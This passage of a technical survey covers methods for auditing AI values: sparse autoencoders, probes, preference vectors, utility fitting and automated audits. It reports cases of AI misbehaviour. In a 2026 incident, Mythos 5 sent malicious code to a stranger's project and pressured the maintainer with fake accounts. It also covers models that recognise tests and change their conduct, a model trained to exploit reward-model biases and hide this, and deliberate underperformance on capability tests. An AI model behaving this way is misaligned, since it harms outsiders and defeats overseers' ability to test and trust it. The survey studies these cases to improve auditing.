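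The features an auditor finds also depend partly on chance. Suppose there is room for only three of those four entries, so two kinds of request have to share one. If the four are equally common and equally distinct, all six possible pairings give the same loss. Because training starts from random values, two runs on the same activations can end with different pairings. One auditor could find a feature for weapons alone, and another a feature for weapons and fraud together. A feature that recurs across several runs is therefore better evidence about the model than one that appears once.

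Some of these failures may be fixable. Smith and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE substantially reduced absorption with a fairly small change to the loss.

### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is never perfect, so an audit can also miss a concept because it lies in the remainder, $\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}$. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations at one layer. They usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs have improved since, but in December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still described the error as significant and reported no sign that it would go away.

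A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

An auditor can learn almost nothing from explained variance about whether a dictionary includes a rare but dangerous concept. Suppose a bioweapon concept is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the activation's variance on those tokens. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the unexplained share of the total variance by one part in a million. An auditor could not detect the omission from the overall error, and training would barely penalize it.

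### Clean features and scattered concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured whether a dictionary with clean features also represents each concept separately, as an auditor might hope. They generated about 382,000 sentences and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and estimated how important each feature was for predicting each concept.

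Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s importance that goes to concept $j$, and $q_{ij}$ the share of concept $j$'s importance that comes from feature $i$. The disentanglement of a feature and the completeness of a concept are

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i q_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1 if the logarithm's base is the number of concepts for $D_i$ and the number of features for $C_j$. Disentanglement is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one concept. Completeness is 1 if a single feature contains all the dictionary's information about the concept.

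Take a dictionary with 16 features, in which harm is spread evenly over the four for weapons, fraud, stalking and poison. Its completeness is

$$C_{\text{harm}} = 1 + 4\cdot\tfrac14\log_{16}\tfrac14 = 0.5$$

If those four features predict only harm, each has a disentanglement of 1. An auditor who checked them one at a time would find no entanglement in any of them. The auditor might then pick the fraud feature as "the" harm feature because it had the highest correlation with harmful requests, even though it would miss three of the four kinds of harm.

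Mueller and colleagues found this pattern in every SAE design they tried. Disentanglement was high, and simple classifiers could recover the concepts almost perfectly from the full list of features, but completeness was relatively low. Predicting a concept as well as the dictionary allowed generally took about ten features.

They expected that steering with clean features would at least affect only the intended concept. To test this, they set the feature most correlated with each concept to five times its maximum strength and used probes at the model's last layer to measure what changed. This made the intended concept more likely, along with many others. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on all the others. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the design. At 0.25, the side effects add up to about four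 times the intended effect.

Each feature changes several concepts by itself, not through interactions with other features. When the researchers steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. If an auditor strengthened a fraud feature and the model refused more often, the auditor couldn't be sure that fraud was the reason, because the text might also have become more negative or more formal. Knowing that the features' effects are additive wouldn't help the auditor tell which of these changes led to the refusals.

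The experiment covers only two small models and four simple concepts, none of which is a value, and it uses sentences generated by a grammar rather than written by people. Harm lacks the precise definition that tense has, so the results for harm could well be worse.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested whether features from a dictionary would make a better detector of harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B than an ordinary linear probe. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features should ignore accidental cues and therefore work better on unfamiliar data.

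The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful test prompts were disguised in ways that weren't in the training data, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals. Each prompt's label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

The ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fitted those examples well but lost accuracy on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

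The lack of a good feature for harmful intent therefore did not mean that the information was missing, but it is less clear what the result shows about dictionaries in general. Marks objects that it doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete, because a probe limited to a few features might not generalise better even with a perfect dictionary. The prompt labellers' notion of harmful intent may not be a combination of a few of the model's concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replies that a small gap would have been acceptable, but one this large means the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs are bad. A reader in the same discussion suggests that the dictionary may contain the model's own version of harmful intent, which overlaps heavily with the labellers' version but doesn't match it.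 The model's version would be more useful for predicting what the model will do.

Marks's objection does not apply to another of the DeepMind experiments, in which the researchers trained a probe on the full reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, with no limit on the number of features. On the unfamiliar data, this probe's AUROC was about 0.95, which was 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations. It ranked roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the other probe. The dictionary had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent, whatever concepts the model uses to store it. On familiar data, the AUROC was only about 0.002 lower, so an auditor who tested the dictionary only on that data would have missed the problem.

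Other comparisons mostly give similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes under difficult conditions and found that adding SAE features to the usual methods did not consistently improve performance. AxBench, a larger benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares ways of detecting and steering known concepts. Mueller and colleagues conclude from it and similar studies that SAEs generally do worse than probes and mean differences, and their own results support this. They advise using labelled examples whenever one knows in advance which concept to look for.

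The dictionary did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data. One of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the success of the ordinary probe that outperformed it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws.

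### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Dictionaries have done better when researchers didn't know which concept to look for. Emergent misalignment is a puzzling case of this kind, in which a model trained to make one narrow kind of mistake, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the model on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

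The researchers had an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they narrowed down in stages:

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the faulty training and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the text incoherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten, which reduced their misalignment.
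4. They read the passages that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature with the greatest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned to imitate morally dubious characters from its original training text. In their account, these characters are more likely to give faulty advice, so training on such advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate them in other answers too.

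A dictionary can reveal features that few auditors would have thought to probe for, such as satirical bad advice. The results are also another example of a concept with no single unit. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce falsehoods. Different faulty datasets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

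The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was faulty, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% faulty data for health advice and 75% for code. The rise at 5% could be a false alarm, since models trained on that mixture passed the test. This is less likely because the feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model gave 0% misaligned answers on the same test but was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight in other tests.

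Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it reliably, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training that changed little else. When they ranked the features using only the faulty training data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor could read 100 labels in an afternoon but would then have to decide which mattered, and Wang and colleagues don't know how well that step would work if the auditor didn't already know what misbehaviour to look for.

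### Recognising harm and refusing

An auditor who does find a "harm" feature has to check that it isn't a refusal feature. Models usually refuse requests they recognise as harmful, so the two are easy to confuse. Goel and colleagues found separate features for detecting harm and for refusing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models also encode harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it.

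Suppose harm shifts the activation by $\mathbf{h}$ and refusal shifts it by $\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are orthogonal unit vectors. An auditor who contrasts refused harmful requests with accepted harmless ones obtains the direction $\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r}$. A harmful request that the model accepts has a reading of 0.71 along this direction, and so does a harmless request that it refuses. The auditor therefore couldn't tell the first, a serious failure, from the second, a nuisance. Labelling prompts by what the user wants, as Smith and colleagues did, avoids this if the examples include both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones.

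*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that in some of the languages with less training data, probes could still detect harm in requests that the models often failed to refuse.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in activation space, but in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues described several directions, as well as "concept cones". A cone consists of all the combinations $\alpha_1\mathbf{r}_1 + \alpha_2\mathbf{r}_2 + \dots$ with no negative coefficients, so refusal can occupy a multidimensional wedge of activation space.

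Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests, by citing danger or illegality, and questions about its own instructions, by explaining that it is a language model. For each kind of request, they found a direction that separates it from ordinary questions. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25 (an angle of about 75 degrees), and the cosine was similar in a smaller model. The usual refusal direction, calculated from the same prompts, had a cosine of 0.68 with the direction for harmful requests and 0.24 with the direction for questions about instructions.

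Both directions come from a comparison with the same ordinary questions, which alone creates overlap, so the overlap of 0.25 is not enough to show that they share a component of refusal. If the average activations for the three kinds of prompt were orthogonal vectors of equal length, the two mean differences would have a cosine of 0.5. Khindkar and Povarova also had only ten prompts of each kind to fit directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where any two groups that small are separable. They treat the directions as candidates and rely on further experiments to show that the two have different effects.

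In another 2026 study, Joad and colleagues examined eleven categories of refusal in two models and found that the directions for these categories differ mainly in their effect on how the model refuses. So an auditor can't assume that a feature found using weapons requests will also be active when the model declines to reveal its instructions.

### When a missing feature is evidence

Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for a particular kind of harm and finds nothing. How much this shows depends on the dictionary's recall $r$, the chance that it would contain a recognisable feature if the model had the concept. If the auditor's initial probability that the model has it is $p$, and the dictionary never suggests a concept the model lacks, then

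$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{no feature}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ starts at 0.5 and recall is 0.08, similar to what three of the designs achieved on synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.48, so the search is hardly worth doing. With a recall of 0.9, the same result lowers it to 0.09, which is substantial evidence of absence.

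Nobody knows the recall for real models, but an auditor can estimate it for a particular kind of concept. If the model can describe 50 obscure crimes and the dictionary has entries for 45 of them, the lack of an entry for another equally obscure crime is informative. The estimate holds only for concepts about as rare and specific as those in the sample. It also depends on the text used to train the dictionary. For example, the SAEs that Sharkey and colleagues cite as lacking a good refusal feature were trained on general text instead of chats.

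The auditor can also train a probe on what the dictionary leaves out, $\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}$. If the probe detects harm there, the dictionary is missing something relevant. But training the probe requires labelled examples of that harm, and an inventory was attractive because it might reveal dangers for which nobody had examples. For those dangers, the auditor has to assume that the dictionary captures unknown concepts as well as known ones. The auditor can't verify this assumption, and including rare concepts does the least to improve the dictionary's training objective.

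### Whether to keep building dictionaries

After their comparison, Smith and colleagues gave research on SAEs a lower priority. They were also influenced by other groups' reports of poor results on steering and on removing knowledge from models. The few successes seemed to involve unusual or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations but no longer thought them likely to transform the field.

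By December 2025 the DeepMind team had also given up fully reverse-engineering models as its main goal. It now judges methods by whether they solve a concrete problem, and recommends trying the simplest ones first. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests rose from zero to about 8%. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better.

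Wang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their own work. SAEs led them to the persona features faster than simpler methods did, and the same features recurred across experiments. DeepMind also considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, so the disagreement is more about how much effort that use deserves.

Marks thinks that only about 35% of the value of interpretability lies in discovering unexpected problems. He thinks more of it lies in cases where an auditor knows the problem but has no data that isolates it. In his example, which is close to sycophancy, a model might tell people either what it thinks is true or what it thinks they believe, and the two give the same answers wherever people are right. If a dictionary has separate features for these, an auditor could tell which one the model relies on without examples in which they differ. Someone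 replying in the same discussion doubts that such cases will be common, since the effort put into interpretability could go into collecting the data instead.

Marks also argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, a rough version should be useful already. He treats SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations, and on that view their incompleteness matters little, except to an auditor who wants to certify that something is absent.

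Auditors can now search without labels in other ways. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already legible, auditors could study them directly, without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. A description can express combinations that have no entry in any dictionary, but the training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the text to be true. A description can also leave things out, so one that doesn't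 mention harm has the same weakness as a dictionary without a harm feature.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, though some work on SAEs continued there in 2026, when Der, Kamath and Thompson described a "turn-averaged" version. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of specific misbehaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Part of the reason is that newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers monitoring activations more urgent.

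## Behavioural tests and the concept of preference

Probes, steering vectors and dictionaries all start from a model's activations. An auditor can also infer a model's preferences from its choices, which works no matter how the model stores those preferences. The hard part is using a record of past choices to predict what the model will choose next.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a method that several later studies follow. They give a model two possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask again with the options swapped, because the order can influence the answer. The combined counts give the probability that the model chooses one option over the other.

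The next step is to summarise all these probabilities with one score per option. Each option $o$ gets a utility that varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. The chance that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then the chance that $x$ has the higher utility on that occasion:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

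*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version in which every variance is 1, so the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$. Fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If the model chose $x$ over $y$ on $n_{xy}$ occasions, the quantity to maximise is

$$\ell = \sum_{x \neq y} n_{xy}\,\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

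Only differences between utilities matter, so the auditor can set one of them to zero.

Suppose an auditor offers an assistant three outcomes: the user learns the right answer, the user feels pleased, or the conversation stays short. The auditor asks the assistant to choose between each pair of outcomes 100 times, 50 times in each order.

| Pair | First option chosen when listed first | First option chosen when listed second | Both orders |
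|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer or pleased user | 45 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 76% |
| Pleased user or short conversation | 44 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 76% |
| Right answer or short conversation | 49 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 92% |

A rate of 76% corresponds to a utility gap of $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.76) = 1.0$. Utilities of 2 for the right answer, 1 for the pleased user and 0 for the short conversation therefore fit the first two rows. They predict a rate of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 92%, which matches the third row. An auditor who had used only one order would have put the first rate at 90% or 62%, depending on which order they used.

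Suppose instead that the model preferred a short conversation to the right answer 76% of the time. Its preferences would then form a cycle, and the best-fitting utilities would all be equal. They would predict 50% for every pair, although the model has a clear preference in each. The auditor would see from the poor fit that no single ranking explains the choices.

Three options are a weak test of consistency, because two utility differences are fitted to only three pairwise choice rates. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios in all 10,296 possible pairs, asking about each pair ten times, and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the model's usual choice. With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, so *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used only 12,500 comparisons, choosing pairs based on earlier results.

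Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. Larger models had more definite preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the first outcome preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B".

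A consistent ranking may not reflect anything we would call a value. If an assistant always picked the option with the shorter description, its choices would fit a ranking perfectly. The auditor can check for this by rewording the options, but has to think of each such rule before testing for it.

### Automated audits

Choosing between two options is very different from doing real tasks, so auditors also test models in extended scenarios. AI systems now do much of this testing. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, starts from written descriptions of scenarios, called seeds. An auditor model acts out each scenario with the model under test and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A model then classifies what happened. Järviniemi and colleagues used UK AISI's version of Petri to follow up the July 2026 incident. They generated 100 simulated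 cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each model attacked an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains public software. Claude Opus 5 was the auditor and also classified the results.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
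| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

An auditor can report the 60% even if Mythos 5 has no discrete unit for harm.

### What conduct leaves open

The zeros in the table are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, but a model that attempts one in 1% of runs would still make none in 300 independent runs about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}$). These runs were not fully independent, because they repeated each scenario three times. They were also all cybersecurity challenges, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle a customer's savings.

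GPT-5.5 has the same delivery rate as Opus 5.5, apparently for a different reason. When it held back, the reasons in its transcripts were mostly practical barriers, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Järviniemi and colleagues treat these reasons as only indicative, because many transcripts contain several. Before the delivery step, GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, which Opus 5.5 never did.

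Sometimes a model's behaviour doesn't show which motive produced it, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose an assistant gives weight $h$ to honesty and $a$ to the user's approval. If the honest answer also pleases the user in every test, the choices depend only on $h + a$, so weights $(h, a)$ of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) predict the same behaviour. If the truth annoys the user, the choice depends on $h - a$, which is 2, 0 or −2 for these weights. The auditor therefore needs a test in which the suspected motives conflict, and has to suspect the right ones to design it.

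A model that suspects it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may attack people it would spare in reality, and the measured attack rate will be too high. If it thinks researchers are testing its alignment, it may hold back, and the rate will be too low. Both kinds of suspicion appeared in UK AISI's scenarios. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are better aligned or better at recognising the test.

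A clean record is also weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model has this suspicion in nine runs out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of its 300 clean runs are then informative, and if it attacked 10% of the time when unsuspecting, it would have about a 4% chance of passing them all ($0.9^{30}$). An auditor can count the suspicions that a model writes down, but others may show up only in its activations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

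### When judgement and conduct disagree

A model's answers to questions and its actions during tasks are both behavioural evidence, and they can also conflict. The best-documented case is the July 2026 incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that no real-world harm resulted.

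Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. In long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

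After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued attacking in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between judgement and conduct was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. An auditor who compares a model's judgement with its conduct should therefore ask for the judgement in several ways.

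The gap has several possible explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. The question itself may also make a model think about harm. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A more worrying possibility is that the model has learned what to say about harm and that its actions show what it prefers. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, such as treating a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI. All 15 favoured the view that the target was simulated, a conclusion that let the task go ahead.

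On a dispositional account of value, both the answers and the attacks belong to the pattern, so Mythos 5 would only partly count as valuing the avoidance of harm. The attacks should count for more when predicting harm. This is also a reason to be cautious about utilities fitted to a model's answers, which are mainly what Mazeika and colleagues measured. A model's answers can also conflict with one another. In the utilities they fitted for GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, though they note that the model may deny such a preference when asked outright.

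### A direction that predicts and controls choices

If conduct can't reveal the motive, an auditor might look for the preference inside the model. Chalmers's difficulty was that training a probe for goals requires knowing the goals already. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, partly avoid it by taking the labels from the model's own choices. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict it from the residual stream at the marker that ends the user's turn:

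$$\hat{\mu} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b$$

The researchers call $\mathbf{w}$ the preference vector. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen, accounting for 75% and 89% of the variation. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. A probe trained on a separate model's representations of the same texts did worse in both cases, so the preference vector probably reflects more than what each task is about.

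The predictions also change with the model's preferences. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", tasks involving cheese scored higher, and the shifts in score correlated at about 0.95 with the shifts in the model's choices. In a stricter test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character either a new interest or a dislike of the same thing. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the matching task's score changed the most of all 50 tasks.

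Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects choice by adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. Moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive raised Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. This steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was not, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Adding the vector to every token raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing some of the results, but that choice is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

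This is one of the clearest cases of a value-relevant direction that can be both read and used, but the direction isn't a discrete unit. Several orthogonal probes predict the preferences, and Gilg and colleagues claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one.

### Whose preferences the direction represents

A language model can play many characters, and the helpful assistant is only the default. The preference vector might represent values the model holds whichever character it plays, the values of the current character, or a general sense of approval.

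Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. They supplied a compliant reply to each request and read the probe at the end of the reply. With Gemma as the ordinary assistant, harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. After a prompt that cast the model as a cruel character who enjoys suffering, harmful exchanges scored 1.15 higher. On the comparison probe, which used the other model's representations, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01, but harmful exchanges still scored lower.

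Values that stayed the same under every character would not reverse, so they can't be all that the vector represents. They could still be part of it. Suppose that the difference in scores is the sum of a fixed part $c$ and a part $v$ that the evil persona exactly reverses:

$$c - v = -4.52, \qquad c + v = 1.15$$

Then $c = -1.69$ and $v = 2.84$, so about 63% of the assistant's aversion to harm would depend on the persona and the rest would be fixed. But the evil persona may like harm less than the assistant dislikes it, in which case the fixed part could be zero.

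Other results suggest that the probe tracks the current character's values. The evil persona's utilities correlate negatively with the assistant's ($-0.146$), so a probe that merely predicted the assistant's preferences should also correlate negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The probe trained on the assistant instead correlates positively with them ($+0.243$), though this accounts for only 6% of the variation, too little to be of much use to an auditor. Steering works much better than prediction. Across six personas, the assistant's vector moved the average chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95.

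The evil persona chose the harmless task when positive steering was applied to that task. This is evidence against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, since positive steering on either task should then have made the persona choose the harmful one.

General approval is harder to exclude. The same probe separates true statements from false ones. On Gemma, the two groups are about 1.9 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores are normally distributed. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the separation reversed to −1.84. Gilg and colleagues argue against a fixed sense of which tasks are good, because each probe's errors lean towards the persona that supplied its training data. Their argument doesn't exclude an approval signal that changes with the persona, which is hard to distinguish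 from the persona's values in choices between tasks. The results best fit a broad signal of how favourable something is from the current character's point of view, so an auditor who read it as honesty or harmlessness would be wrong once the character changed.

The evidence for this is mostly from Gemma. On Qwen, and on both models when the researchers read the probe at the end of the request instead of the reply, the evil persona only shrank the difference in probe scores between harmful and harmless tasks. Prompted characters may also differ from trained ones. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the new character's utilities. Probes transferred better to milder characters that other researchers had trained into a small Llama model. Many auditors worry about training that quietly changes a model's character,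 and a probe calibrated on the assistant might miss such a change.

### Reading at one layer and steering at another

In Gemma, the preference vector works best for reading preferences at layer 32 but best for steering them at layer 23, and steering has most of its effect between layers 17 and 26. Part of the reason may be that the best directions for reading and steering generally differ. The timing of when information moves between tokens probably matters too. The researchers steered the task tokens but read the probe at the end of the message. Information about a task has to pass from its own tokens to later ones to influence the choice. Steering at layer 23 can change that information before it moves on, while steering at layer 32 may be too late. The later layers could still be best for reading because the end of the message has gathered more information about the task by then.

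Gilg and colleagues swapped activations between runs and found that the marker at the end of the message matters for the choice mainly in the middle layers. This gives the account some support, but they did not test the timing directly. An auditor who steered only at the best layer for reading could have concluded that the direction had little to do with choice.

### A variable that can be read but does not control choice

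Sometimes steering fails even when the reading is good. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a pattern in human gambling. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less after a loss they have settled. They investigated whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and settled outcomes, and whether it uses that difference when it places a bet.

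The researchers computed a mean-difference direction from paper to settled outcomes at layer 18, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. The direction separated the two kinds of prompt in new examples, including some that a different AI model had written. They then steered along it while Gemma chose a wager of between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the steering strength, and steering the other way also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero every time. If Gemma's wagers depended on the direction, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects.

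Without steering, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 francs higher. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for prompt features such as the topic and the size of the gain or loss, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who relied on the first figure might have reported that the model's sense of whether a loss was final drives its willingness to take risks.

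The null result is limited because it comes from one small model, steered only at the last token, and about a quarter of the steered prompts gave no usable comparison. Whether a loss is settled is also a fact about the situation rather than a preference, so there was less reason to expect it to control choice than to expect this of a vector fitted to choices.

That last difference can't be the whole explanation, because Gilg and colleagues failed similarly with the preference vector itself. Their probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, yet none of the methods they tried could steer Qwen's choices in the same way. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which may respond differently to steering at a single layer. It is also larger, and may keep the preferences of different characters more separate.

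## Which methods find values planted on purpose

When a probe predicts Qwen's choices well but steering fails to change them, researchers have no known answer to check either result against. They have therefore compared methods directly on model organisms, where the planted values are known.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what objective its makers had planted in it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found the objective.

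The objective was a kind of sycophancy towards the training process instead of the user. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which scores replies in place of a human rater. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the objective was planted in a version built from Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about the biases and exploits them, not just list its odd habits.

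Human teams can't play again once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues later gave the game to AI agents. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the invented documents were missing from the SAE's training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. If so, the SAE would be little help to an auditor without the training data, while an auditor with the data could search it directly.

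Conversation has limits too. In another game from 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on capability tests.

### AuditBench

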